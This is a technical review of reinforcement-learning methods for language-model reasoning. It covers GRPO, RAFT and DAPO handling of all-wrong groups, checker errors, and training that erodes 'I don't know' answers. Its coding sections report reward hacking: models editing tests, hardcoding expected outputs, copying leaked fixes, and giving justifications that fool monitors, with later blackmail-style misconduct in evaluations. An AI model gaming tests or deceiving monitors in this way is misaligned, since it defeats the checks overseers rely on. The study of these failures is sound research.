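In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared methods that differ in how they treat prompts on which every answer is wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on Numina-Math, which contains about 860,000 problems ranging from school exercises to olympiads. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a checker gave correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1.

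Their version of RAFT trains only on correct answers, so it skips a group of four wrong answers. Reinforce, used here without a baseline, gives each of the four a reward of −1 and makes it less likely. GRPO gives each an advantage of zero.

The paper's formula for RAFT doesn't quite match its description. The formula keeps every answer that ties for the highest reward in its group, which would include all four answers when all four are wrong. The text makes clear that the method is meant to drop them, but anyone who implemented the formula literally would select answers by relative rank.

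The scores below are average accuracy on three maths benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem. RAFT++ adds to RAFT PPO's clipping and a correction for training on answers from a slightly older version of the model.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 23.6% | 14.0% |
| RAFT | 49.9% | 26.3% |
| RAFT++ | 52.5% | 27.5% |
| Reinforce | 52.9% | 23.4% |
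| PPO | 51.8% | 27.0% |
| GRPO | 53.9% | 29.4% |

RAFT++ finished within two points of GRPO on both models, although it trained only on correct answers. It learned faster at first, then slowed after about 100 rounds, and GRPO overtook it. By then its answers had become much less varied, which makes new solutions harder to find.

On LLaMA, plain Reinforce did worse than either version of RAFT. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues changed one part of Reinforce at a time. Dropping prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong raised the training reward most, while dropping those whose answers were all correct helped little. Dropping both gives a method they call Reinforce-Rej, which performed about as well as GRPO and kept the model closer to its starting point. Also dividing the rewards by their standard deviation added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO's advantage over Reinforce comes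 mainly from ignoring prompts with only wrong answers, not from normalising rewards.

One result doesn't fit this explanation. Subtracting the group average also gives every answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of zero, so it should protect the model as well as dropping the group does, but it did not improve the reward. Dropping a group also removes it from the batch average, which makes the remaining updates larger, and this may explain part of the difference. The ablation used only the LLaMA model and reports training curves, not test scores. It is good evidence that penalising every answer in an all-wrong group hurt that model, but weaker evidence about why GRPO works.

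### The cost of discarding, and resampling

A trainer who discards all-wrong groups, in which every attempt at a problem fails, gets no signal from the problems the model most needs to learn. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls these problems the "dead zone". On its set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that checkpoints with more all-wrong groups performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. This is weak evidence that discarding the groups does harm, because a worse model produces more of them anyway.

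*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling prompts until every group in the batch contains both right and wrong answers. The developers added this resampling after four other changes to GRPO, training Qwen2.5-32B and testing it on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Plain GRPO scored 30%, the first four changes raised the score to 42%, and resampling raised it to 50%. Resampling gave the largest gain of any change, although the gains might have differed had the changes been added in another order. It also reached a given score in fewer training steps, which made up for the extra sampling.

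Resampling fills the batch mostly with other problems. DAPO draws 16 answers per prompt, so a problem with a 1% pass rate produces both correct and incorrect answers only 15% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, and instead draws more answers to harder prompts. At a 1% pass rate, a trainer needs 69 answers for an even chance of at least one success and 299 for a 95% chance. *Max Out GRPO Signal* makes success more likely by giving the model the opening of a reference solution, so it only works on problems that have one.

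*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that resampling limited accuracy after about step 75 and required more computation. Its explanation is that resampling can remove a prompt's correct answers and leave the inferior ones. But DAPO drops whole groups of answers, so this explanation doesn't fit and the cause is unclear.

### Learning from wrong answers alone

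In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its correct answers to 7,500 problems from MATH. They trained another only on its wrong answers, to make those answers less likely. They had to switch off reward normalisation for both, because it would have turned a batch of identical rewards into zeros. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

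| Training signal | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Wrong answers, plus correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

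Training on correct answers alone, which is what an absolute filter does, improved single attempts but nearly tripled the share of MATH problems that 256 attempts could not solve, from 3.1% to 8.8%. Training on wrong answers alone gave most of the same improvement without this loss. (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points there is a single problem.)

Penalising wrong answers works well if the right answer is among the most likely alternatives. On a hard prompt, most of the probability removed from a wrong answer is likely to move to other wrong answers, as in CoRPO's three-verdict example.

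The experiment also doesn't isolate all-wrong groups, because many of the wrong answers came from problems that the model sometimes solved. Zhu and colleagues report that training on wrong answers alone made the model noticeably worse after hundreds of steps, and that adding the correct answers at low weight prevented this. Wang and colleagues found that updates in negative-only training steadily moved a model towards its final answers, whereas the negative updates within PPO and GRPO did not. Results from training on wrong answers alone may therefore not carry over to training on both correct and wrong answers.

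### A fixed penalty for all-wrong groups

Nie and colleagues argue for using groups in which every answer is wrong. Their method gives every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1, whatever the rest of the group scored. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after 200 steps, averaged over five to seven runs.

| Group size | GRPO with group average | Fixed +1 and −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
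| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

With rewards of +1 and −1, the fixed rule is the same as the plain Reinforce that lost to GRPO in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because many of the GSM8K problems were not hard for the model. The untrained model scored 25.5% in the main test but 81.4% in another test, which sampled answers of up to 512 tokens to 200 questions. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens, so many failures were probably unfinished answers. In the test with longer answers, the fixed rule led GRPO by 93.2% to 85.3%, a much smaller gap than in the main test.

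Results on harder material were mixed. On a MATH test set with groups of four, the fixed rule scored 36.8% against GRPO's 31.8%, in a single run of each. With groups of eight, the fixed rule averaged 29.3% over three runs, which ranged from 21.4% to 43.4%, against GRPO's 32.3%. The fixed rule did not improve the GSM8K score of a two-billion-parameter model that started at 17.4%.

Nie and colleagues prove that penalising all-wrong groups raises the pass rate p on average, by an amount proportional to (1−p)^(G−1) × ∇p, where ∇p is the direction that raises p fastest. But ∇p is small on hard prompts, so the method may struggle when right answers are very rare. If a single raw score determines whether an answer is right or wrong, its effect on the pass rate is p(1−p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0099 when p is 1%. The useful part of the update is therefore about 25 times weaker at 1%, and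 it is zero if the model has no chance of a right answer. Every sampled failure still gets a full penalty, so noise can easily outweigh the useful part.

*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) returns to ranking by scoring each wrong answer on how closely the model's internal activations match a direction associated with correct answers. Training then relies on this score to identify the best answer in a group where all are wrong.

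### One false pass among eight wrong answers

Ignoring all-wrong groups protects the model only when the checker recognises wrong answers. Suppose it mistakenly passes one of eight. The group average is then 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the false pass gets an advantage of

(1 − 0.125) / 0.33 = +2.65,

and each of the other seven gets −0.38. The exact value is √7. As *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out, neither the content of an answer nor the model's confidence affects it. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, as in *ThinkPrior* (2026), gives +2.47.)

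If every attempt at a problem is wrong but the checker mistakenly passes one, GRPO gives that answer the largest advantage possible in a pass/fail group of that size. The advantage is +2.65 in a group of eight and +3.87 in a group of 16, whereas a correct answer gets only +1 when half its group is correct. GRPO's extra weight on rare successes helps when the model finally solves a hard problem, but it applies equally to a rare mistake by the checker. A correctness filter would also train on the false pass, but with no more weight than any other accepted answer.

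Resampling makes the effect of checker errors worse. Suppose the model cannot solve a problem and the checker passes 1% of wrong answers. About 7.7% of groups of eight then contain a false pass, and only these groups give GRPO a training signal on that problem. DAPO's rule keeps them and discards the groups that were graded correctly. Drawing more answers to hard prompts also makes a false pass more likely.

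How much this matters depends on the checker. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that rule-based maths checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. At least 99% of the answers they accept are right. On a MATH test set, one such checker passed no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. A language model used as the checker passed 33.6% of wrong answers. If its mistakes were independent, it would pass at least one answer in 96% of groups of eight wrong answers.

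Random false passes do less harm than this figure suggests. If every wrong answer to a problem is equally likely to pass, the large advantages go to different answers each time and cancel on average. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on the MATH test set when the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they flipped the rewards on 30% of the questions.

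When false passes favour the same wrong answer on many prompts, their effects add up. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) trained a model on 64 prompts with a checker that accepted one chosen wrong answer to each, and varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer while keeping the checker's error rate fixed. Training suppressed wrong answers that few prompts shared and amplified those that many shared. Deliberate exploits, which often work on many prompts, are an extreme case of this.

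### Checker errors within a group

The 96% estimate assumes that the checker's errors within a group are independent. Xin estimated their correlation at 0.53 for rule-based checkers. Eight answers with that correlation provide as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones, by a standard formula from survey statistics (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7). The correlation was near zero for answers with units written as text and between 0.47 and 0.69 for fractions, square roots and symbolic expressions, which are harder to parse.

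If false passes cluster, fewer all-wrong groups will contain one, but those that do will tend to contain several. Under GRPO, two false passes in a group of eight each get an advantage of +1.73. If the checker passes all eight, every advantage is zero, whereas a correctness filter would train on all eight. GRPO's comparison within the group cancels a mistake that affects every answer, much as RAFT's ranking cancels a constant added to every reward. But the advantages are also zero when the checker rejects eight correct answers for their notation, so the model learns nothing from a problem it has solved.

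Xin's estimate is indirect because it comes from the rule-based verdicts rather than the 5,556 answers that people labelled, and some of the correlation may reflect how difficult each problem is. Replacing one rule-based checker with another changed the sign of at least one advantage in no more than 0.83% of groups. Xin did not train a model, so the effect of clustered errors on learning remains untested.

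### When the majority is wrong

Some methods use no answer key and treat the model's most common answer as correct. The reward is still pass/fail, but the rule is relative, because the most common answer passes even when every answer is wrong. An all-wrong group therefore still gives a signal unless its answers are all the same.

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 32 answers to one problem. Eighteen are the same wrong answer, ten are correct, and four are other wrong answers. The table shows the advantages that GRPO would assign.

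| Answers | Advantage with majority vote | Advantage with an answer key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 with the common wrong answer | +0.88 | −0.67 |
| 10 correct | −1.13 | +1.48 |
| 4 with other wrong answers | −1.13 | −0.67 |

When the majority answer is wrong, each update in majority-vote training makes that majority larger and the correct answer harder to recover. Overall reward accuracy can stay high while this happens, because wrong answers outside the majority still correctly get zero. When Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by majority vote, about 94% of its rewards were correct, but 82% of the errors at the end of training were wrong answers marked correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a longer run in which reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

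Shen and colleagues address this by adding an absolute test. They train a second model on a separate set of problems with known answers, giving extra weight to majority answers that are wrong and minority answers that are correct. This model scores the most common answer from 0 to 9 and accepts it at 5 or above. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most common one. If neither passes, every candidate gets zero reward and GRPO skips the group.

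On the same 92,160 answers, the test removed 73% of the false passes and kept 98% as many correct rewards as majority voting. However, about 18% of the groups that had provided a signal no longer did. Accuracy improved in all nine combinations of trained model, benchmark and second model, though sometimes only slightly. For Qwen3-1.7B on a set of competition problems, reward accuracy rose from 75% to 89% and single-attempt accuracy from 56.1% to 59.4%, which closed 38.5% of the gap to training with true answers.

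## Coding tasks that only an exploit can pass

A test suite can contain a wrong test. For example, a task might ask for a function that doubles its input, while one test expects 5 for an input of 2. A correct program fails that test, so an absolute rule that requires passing every test rejects every honest answer. Any answer it accepts must be an exploit, meaning one that earns reward through a flaw in the scorer rather than by doing the task. This is an extreme case of what can happen on hard prompts, where bad answers can outnumber good ones among those accepted.

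### ImpossibleBench

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a benchmark of coding tasks that only an exploit can pass. It uses 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes a reported bug in open-source software. A language model altered the tests in one of two ways. The "one-off" version makes one expected answer wrong, for example by changing a count from 2 to 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected answer, so no ordinary program can pass both.

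Each SWE-bench task was kept only if the original bug fix failed the altered tests. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions to run, so a few of its 103 altered problems may still be solvable.

The instructions told models to follow the written specification and not to modify the tests, so the pass rate measures cheating and should be zero. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Some models mostly edited the tests, while others also wrote programs that recognised the test inputs. On the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 passed only three of the 103 (2.9%). Even three passes can still cause trouble in training, because a filter would keep only those answers.

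### Training on the 103 problems

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, turned the 103 LiveCodeBench problems into a training environment and trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on it with GRPO, in five runs of 24 steps each. A wrong program could pass by interfering with the test run or by containing the expected outputs. The system prompt described both methods, so the experiment shows how training spreads a known exploit, not how long a model takes to discover one.

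Some runs never learned to exploit the tests, but in the runs that did, nearly every answer was an exploit by the end. GRPO with pass/fail rewards would produce this pattern, because the model learns nothing from groups in which every answer fails, while the only passing answer in a group is strongly reinforced.

Jose and Stastny then tested the models' behaviour outside coding. An automated auditor put each model through 101 scenarios, and a judge scored it on eight kinds of misconduct. In two further tests, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking the rules. The ten scores, where higher is worse, averaged about 0.24 for the original model and between 0.25 and 0.36 for the runs that learned to exploit. Runs that never learned to exploit showed no such rise.

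As a control, they trained models in a version of the environment with the flaws patched. These models did not learn to exploit the tests, and their misalignment scores were lower. This suggests that the exploits caused the change, rather than the training itself. But if the patched version kept the wrong tests, no answer could pass, and the control would resemble no training more than training on honest solutions.

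The effect on the original model also depends heavily on the blackmail test. Jose and Stastny report that without this test, the average rose only from 0.265 to 0.298. The evidence is stronger for a second set of models, which they first trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented exploiting tests as acceptable. These models' average on the same nine scores rose from 0.298 to 0.432 in the flawed environment and to 0.334 in the patched one. The documents made the models speak more favourably of exploits but did not prevent the wider misconduct.

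A system prompt that described exploits as acceptable during training worked better. Models trained with it still learned to exploit the tests, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to do so. The wider damage from an accepted exploit therefore depends partly on how the training prompt describes it.

Exploits learned on one set of tasks can carry over to another. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on other coding environments with exploitable flaws, and its cheating rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench problems rose from 3% to 38%. The model still learned to cheat when it had first been trained on a set of rules that included "never game an evaluation".

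A task that is too hard for the model can have the same effect as an impossible one. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 difficult programming problems. When the system prompt described the evaluator's flaws, the pass rate rose during training but stayed near zero under a stricter evaluator. Prompts that prohibited exploits delayed and reduced them but did not stop them.

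### What each rule selects

Suppose a task has ten tests, one of which is wrong, and the model writes eight answers. A correct program passes nine tests, and an exploit passes all ten.

| Rule | No exploit among the eight | One exploit | Eight exploits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold: all ten tests must pass | Keeps nothing | Keeps the exploit | Keeps all eight |
| Best of eight, pass/fail reward | Keeps a random failure | Keeps the exploit | Keeps one exploit |
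| Best of eight, share of tests passed | Keeps the best honest answer | Keeps the exploit | Keeps one exploit |
| GRPO, pass/fail reward | No signal | Exploit gets +2.65 | No signal |

Ranking by the share of tests passed works well on this task until an exploit appears. A program that counts as a failure here may do exactly what the specification requires. A threshold of nine tests out of ten would accept that program too, but on a task with ten correct tests it would also accept programs with a bug.

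Once an exploit appears, every rule selects it. If 2% of the model's answers are exploits, 15% of groups of eight contain at least one. Exploits then make up 15% of what best-of-eight keeps for this task and 100% of what the threshold keeps. Both rules keep nearly the same number of exploits, about 15 per hundred groups under best-of-eight and 16 under the threshold. The other answers that best-of-eight keeps are honest failures, which are useful only if the scorer gives partial credit.

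### Copied solutions in ordinary training

Exploits can also crowd out honest answers on solvable tasks. Developers often build coding tasks from bugs that a public project has already fixed. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), they usually copy the whole project and reset it to its state before the fix. The copy may still contain the fix, and a model that finds it can pass the hidden tests without solving the problem.

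Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MACO-RL*, measured how often a model copied from exposed reference solutions in CodeWorld, one of their task sets. Each task asks the model to add features across several files of a software project, and an attempt earns a reward only if it passes all the required tests. In one early run, the model copied in 12.33% of all attempts but in 42.84% of those with a positive reward. Keeping only the passing attempts would therefore have multiplied the share of copying by about 3.5.

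The two percentages imply that attempts that copied were 3.5 times as likely to earn a reward as the average attempt, and 5.3 times as likely as attempts that did not copy. If a model learned to reproduce the mix of accepted attempts exactly, and the 5.3 ratio stayed the same, copying would make up 43% of attempts after one round of filtering, 80% after two and 96% after three.

The actual run used a relative method close to GRPO rather than filtering. This method also gives a large advantage to a copied solution when it is the only one in its group to pass.

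Zhang and colleagues repaired the environments but did not change the selection rule. They deleted the project history that exposed the fixes, along with leftover build files, installed copies of the project and duplicate source directories. They also protected the test files from tampering. They do not report how common copying was afterwards.

The same project had trouble with a lenient grader on office tasks, where any score of at least 0.70 earned the full reward. One attempt earned it even though the system had rejected 90 of its tool calls as malformed. Two training steps later, every office attempt in the batch contained such errors, and rewards collapsed. Training failed again after the developers deducted 0.1 per error, and once more after they shortened the attempts. It became stable only when they also ended any attempt at its first malformed call and gave it zero reward. This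 rule added a second absolute test, and a high score from the grader could not offset a failure on it.

### Removing impossible tasks

A trainer can find many impossible tasks by running a known solution to each task against its tests. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes such a check. The tests for a bug fix must fail before the reference fix and pass after it, with the same result in eight repeated runs. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues did the reverse and kept only tasks that the original fix failed.

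The check misses tests that accept the reference solution but reject other correct ones, for instance by requiring a detail the task never mentions. An honest model can then pass only by guessing that detail. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% have tests that reject correct solutions.

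Pass rates are a poor substitute for this check. A task the model has never passed may be impossible or just hard, and once the model has learned an exploit, its high pass rate makes an impossible task look easy.

Models can flag broken tasks so that developers can repair the tests. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for human attention, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. But if the tests alone determine the reward, a flag scores zero, the same as a failed program, so training does not reinforce flagging.

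Flaws can remain in training environments even after careful preparation. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of environments during the run, although the developers had audited the environments in advance. Some environments had leaked answers, and others included tasks with no problem statement. Xiaomi's developers had a separate agent search for exploits and repeated the cleaning until the agent found none, but they still audited attempts throughout training.

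### Auditing what passed

Rajan audited the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model. An absolute rule had already accepted this data, which consisted of 5,016 attempts that passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of the attempts and their reference fixes on extra inputs. In 19.4% of the comparisons, the two behaved differently in a situation that the task described. Not all of these differences were errors. A language model reviewed them and judged 6.9% of the 873 attempts to be wrong fixes. Estimates from further reviews ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%, but no person labelled any of the attempts.

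Some of the wrong fixes were plain mistakes, while others exploited the tests. One of these checked for the random numbers that the tests used and looked up the answers in a table. The audit doesn't measure how much such examples harmed the model. Rajan cites one experiment on a set of Python problems in which leaky tests changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20 points.

During training, an audit can change an exploit's reward before the trainer calculates advantages. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a grader that, for most coding tasks, examines groups containing both passes and failures and sets an attempt's reward to zero if it confirms that the attempt relied on a leaked answer. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, one of them by copying. Before any division by the standard deviation, both passes have an advantage of +0.75. After the correction, the honest one has +0.875 and the copied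 one −0.125. If the copied attempt was the only pass, all eight rewards become zero and the group gives no signal. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the run, although this excludes any the grader missed.

The language models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of exploits on the LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Some models justified an exploit as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the explanation. If a monitor with those SWE-bench detection rates had checked the rewarded CodeWorld attempts and rejected no honest ones, copying would have made up 21% to 30% of the remaining attempts instead of 43%. On an impossible task, the same monitor would let fewer exploits through, but every accepted solution would still be an exploit, so auditing is no substitute for removing these tasks.

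A second set of tests can avoid the need to judge a model's explanations, but only if it differs from the first in a way that exposes the exploit. The strict evaluator that Hu and colleagues used for auditing blocked interference with the test run but used the same test inputs, so programs with hardcoded answers still passed.

New tests can also be wrong. Rajan found that 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to block exploits failed on the reference fix. Adding one of them to the suite would have made a solvable task impossible. Rajan therefore kept a new test only if the reference fix passed it and the wrong fix failed it. This produced usable tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM-32B data.

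## Unanswerable questions: how training on correct answers removes refusals

Some questions have no answer, such as a maths problem that omits a necessary number, and others ask for facts the model never learned. Abstaining is the best response to both kinds, but if only correct answers earn reward, it scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. Similarly, a coding model earns nothing for flagging a broken task if the tests alone determine the reward.

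When abstentions and wrong answers earn the same reward, a threshold that passes only correct answers rejects every abstention, and best-of-N prefers any correct candidate to an abstention. The rules differ only when no candidate is correct. The threshold then keeps nothing, while best-of-N keeps one candidate at random. If 30% of those candidates are abstentions, best-of-N keeps an abstention 30% of the time and a wrong answer the rest of the time, so it doesn't tend to make abstention more common.

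Under GRPO, an abstention in a group with a correct answer gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer. GRPO therefore makes the model abstain less often on questions it sometimes gets right, but doesn't change how often it abstains on questions it always gets wrong.

Dropping an unanswerable question from the training data doesn't ensure that the model will keep refusing it, because training on other questions changes the same weights. If 30% of a model's sampled replies are abstentions, a correctness filter removes them all. Every remaining example shows a question followed by an answer, and nothing in the data shows which questions the model should decline.

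### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the argument precise in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including an abstention, scores 0, an answer with a chance p of being right has an expected score of p. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, however small p is. For example, guessing a random birthday for each of 365 strangers will score about one point and produce about 364 false statements, while abstaining every time will score zero. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

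They mainly criticize benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular ones they examined give "I don't know" no credit, and the tenth may score it below a fair answer that contains some invented facts. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. The argument applies even more directly when the same 0/1 score is the training reward.

A guess at an unanswerable maths problem is never correct, so it earns zero, the same as an abstention. The grading therefore gives no reason to prefer guessing. If training makes models answer such problems anyway, the habit presumably carries over from answerable ones.

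### The hallucination-tax experiment

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that it does carry over. They used PPO to train four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 maths problems, mostly from competitions. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

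The tests used three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 maths word problems from the UMWP collection, 1,032 factual questions from another collection, SelfAware (such as where all aliens are located), and 246 maths problems that Shi and colleagues created. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make these from solvable problems, for instance by deleting a condition or making it vague, and then checked the results by hand.

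One of the original problems starts with consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, beginning with 1. Someone erases one number, the rest average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. Without the condition that the numbers begin with 1, the answer could be 7, 21, 37 or 40. Given the version without it, a model that had undergone the standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers, which the problem didn't state, and correctly calculated 37 from that assumption.

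Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals were not common to begin with, and the test counted only an exact "I don't know" in the answer box, so a reply that explained the flaw instead would have counted as a failure to refuse.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only refusals on them. The table compares the models after each kind of training. AMC23 is a set of 40 solvable competition problems.

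| Model | UMWP refusals, standard training | UMWP refusals, 10% unanswerable | AMC23 accuracy, standard training | AMC23 accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |

Three of the models learned to refuse most unanswerable questions. The smallest needed a larger share of these questions in its training data. When they made up 30% of the data, it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions. Reinforcement learning can reward only the refusals that a model produces, and this model probably produced too few at first.

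Accuracy on the other four solvable benchmarks fell by at most five percentage points. The drop on AMC23 was larger, but eight points there is only about three problems. Excessive refusal probably did not cause the smallest model's ten-point loss, since that model still refused almost no unanswerable maths problems. Some of the drop may be due to chance or to having fewer solvable problems to train on.

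The method works only if the trainer knows which questions are unanswerable. A refusal gets zero reward on a solvable problem that is too hard for the model, so the reward teaches the model to recognise flawed problems rather than its own limits. Suppose a problem is unanswerable with probability q, and the model solves an answerable one with probability p. The expected reward is q for refusing and (1 − q) × p for answering. If 10% of problems were unanswerable, a model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would do best to refuse whenever p was below 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. If 50% were unanswerable, it would do best to refuse everything.

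Real models can partly tell solvable problems from unanswerable ones, but this calculation may help explain why too many unanswerable problems did harm. Llama's average accuracy on the solvable benchmarks was 25% when unanswerable problems made up half the training data and 36% when there were none. Errors in the rewritten problems may have added to the harm. In a hand-checked sample, only 87% of o3-mini's rewrites were properly unanswerable, so training sometimes rewarded refusals of problems that had a solution.

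Training on unanswerable maths also raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on SelfAware's factual questions from 1% to 94%. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But the only answerable questions in the tests were maths, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored even better.

Refusals have also declined in other experiments. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training models to reason raised their accuracy but made them abstain less often when they should. In the Tülu models, reinforcement learning with checkable answers lowered abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions and also attributes the reasoning models' weaker abstention to their reasoning training.

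These models may still be able to recognise a flawed question. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, report that reasoning models often identify the missing information in their written reasoning, then invent an assumption and answer anyway. They trained models from the Qwen3 family on a single unanswerable arithmetic problem, to imitate copies of themselves that were instructed to abstain. Ten updates were enough to improve abstention on seven benchmarks, which included history and graduate-level science. So little training could hardly have taught the models to detect missing information in all these subjects, so they probably had that ability already.

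### Does plain filtering do the same?

PPO and GRPO can directly make a model less likely to abstain, whereas filtering only trains it on other replies, so filtering might remove refusals more slowly. No published study seems to measure refusals before and after fine-tuning with a plain correctness filter.

The closest evidence comes from *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compared several training methods on factual questions. The table shows averages over four benchmarks for models without access to a search tool.

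| Training method | Llama-3.1-8B: correct | Llama-3.1-8B: wrong | Llama-3.1-8B: abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Qwen2.5-7B: wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 32% | 53% | 15% | 23% | 61% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 25% | 75% | 0% | 21% | 79% | 0% |
| GRPO, +1 if correct, otherwise −1 | 37% | 63% | 0% | 29% | 71% | 1% |
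| Filtering, with "I don't know" for failed questions | 32% | 57% | 12% | 24% | 48% | 28% |

Fine-tuning on reference answers eliminated abstention in both models. This suggests that filtering may also reduce abstention, since both methods train the model only on answers, not refusals. But the result could overstate the effect of plain filtering, because many of the reference answers are facts the model didn't know, while a filter keeps only answers the model produced itself.

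Unlike plain filtering, the method in the last row includes abstentions in the training data. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and treated the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was correct. For those questions, they trained the model on a sample that ended in "I don't know". Both models still abstained after this training, Llama slightly less often than before and Qwen more often.

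A question can be misclassified even with 256 samples. If each of the model's guesses has a 1% chance of being right, there is a 92% chance that at least one will be correct. The question then counts as known, and the model is trained on an answer it guessed by luck.

An older experiment shows that training only on answers doesn't always reduce refusals. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three models on questions with their true answers, then tested them on questions with false premises, such as why mice can catch cats. The refusal rate fell from 10% to 2% for OpenLLaMA-3B and from 24% to 6% for LLaMA-13B, but it rose from 9% to 18% for LLaMA-7B, for unclear reasons.

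### Labelling failed questions instead of dropping them

One clear benefit of dropping questions that the model cannot answer is that it makes fewer mistakes on other questions. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained a PaLM 2 model on factual questions grouped by how reliably the original model could answer them. After long training on facts it had never produced, the model answered 26% of test questions correctly, compared with 43% after equally long training on facts it sometimes produced. It learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it did so it gave more wrong answers to other questions. Removing the unknown facts prevented most of this damage.

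A correctness filter automatically drops unanswerable questions, because they have no correct samples to keep. But it also discards the examples that could have taught the model when to express doubt.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues propose R-Tuning, which keeps these examples and labels them. The original model answers each training question once, and a program checks the answer. Every training example then contains the question, the true answer, a prompt asking whether the model is sure, and "I am sure" if the original model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong.

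A variant called R-Tuning-R teaches the model to refuse outright by replacing the true answer to each question the model got wrong with a phrase such as "The answer is unknown". After this training, LLaMA-13B refused 99% of the false-premise questions.

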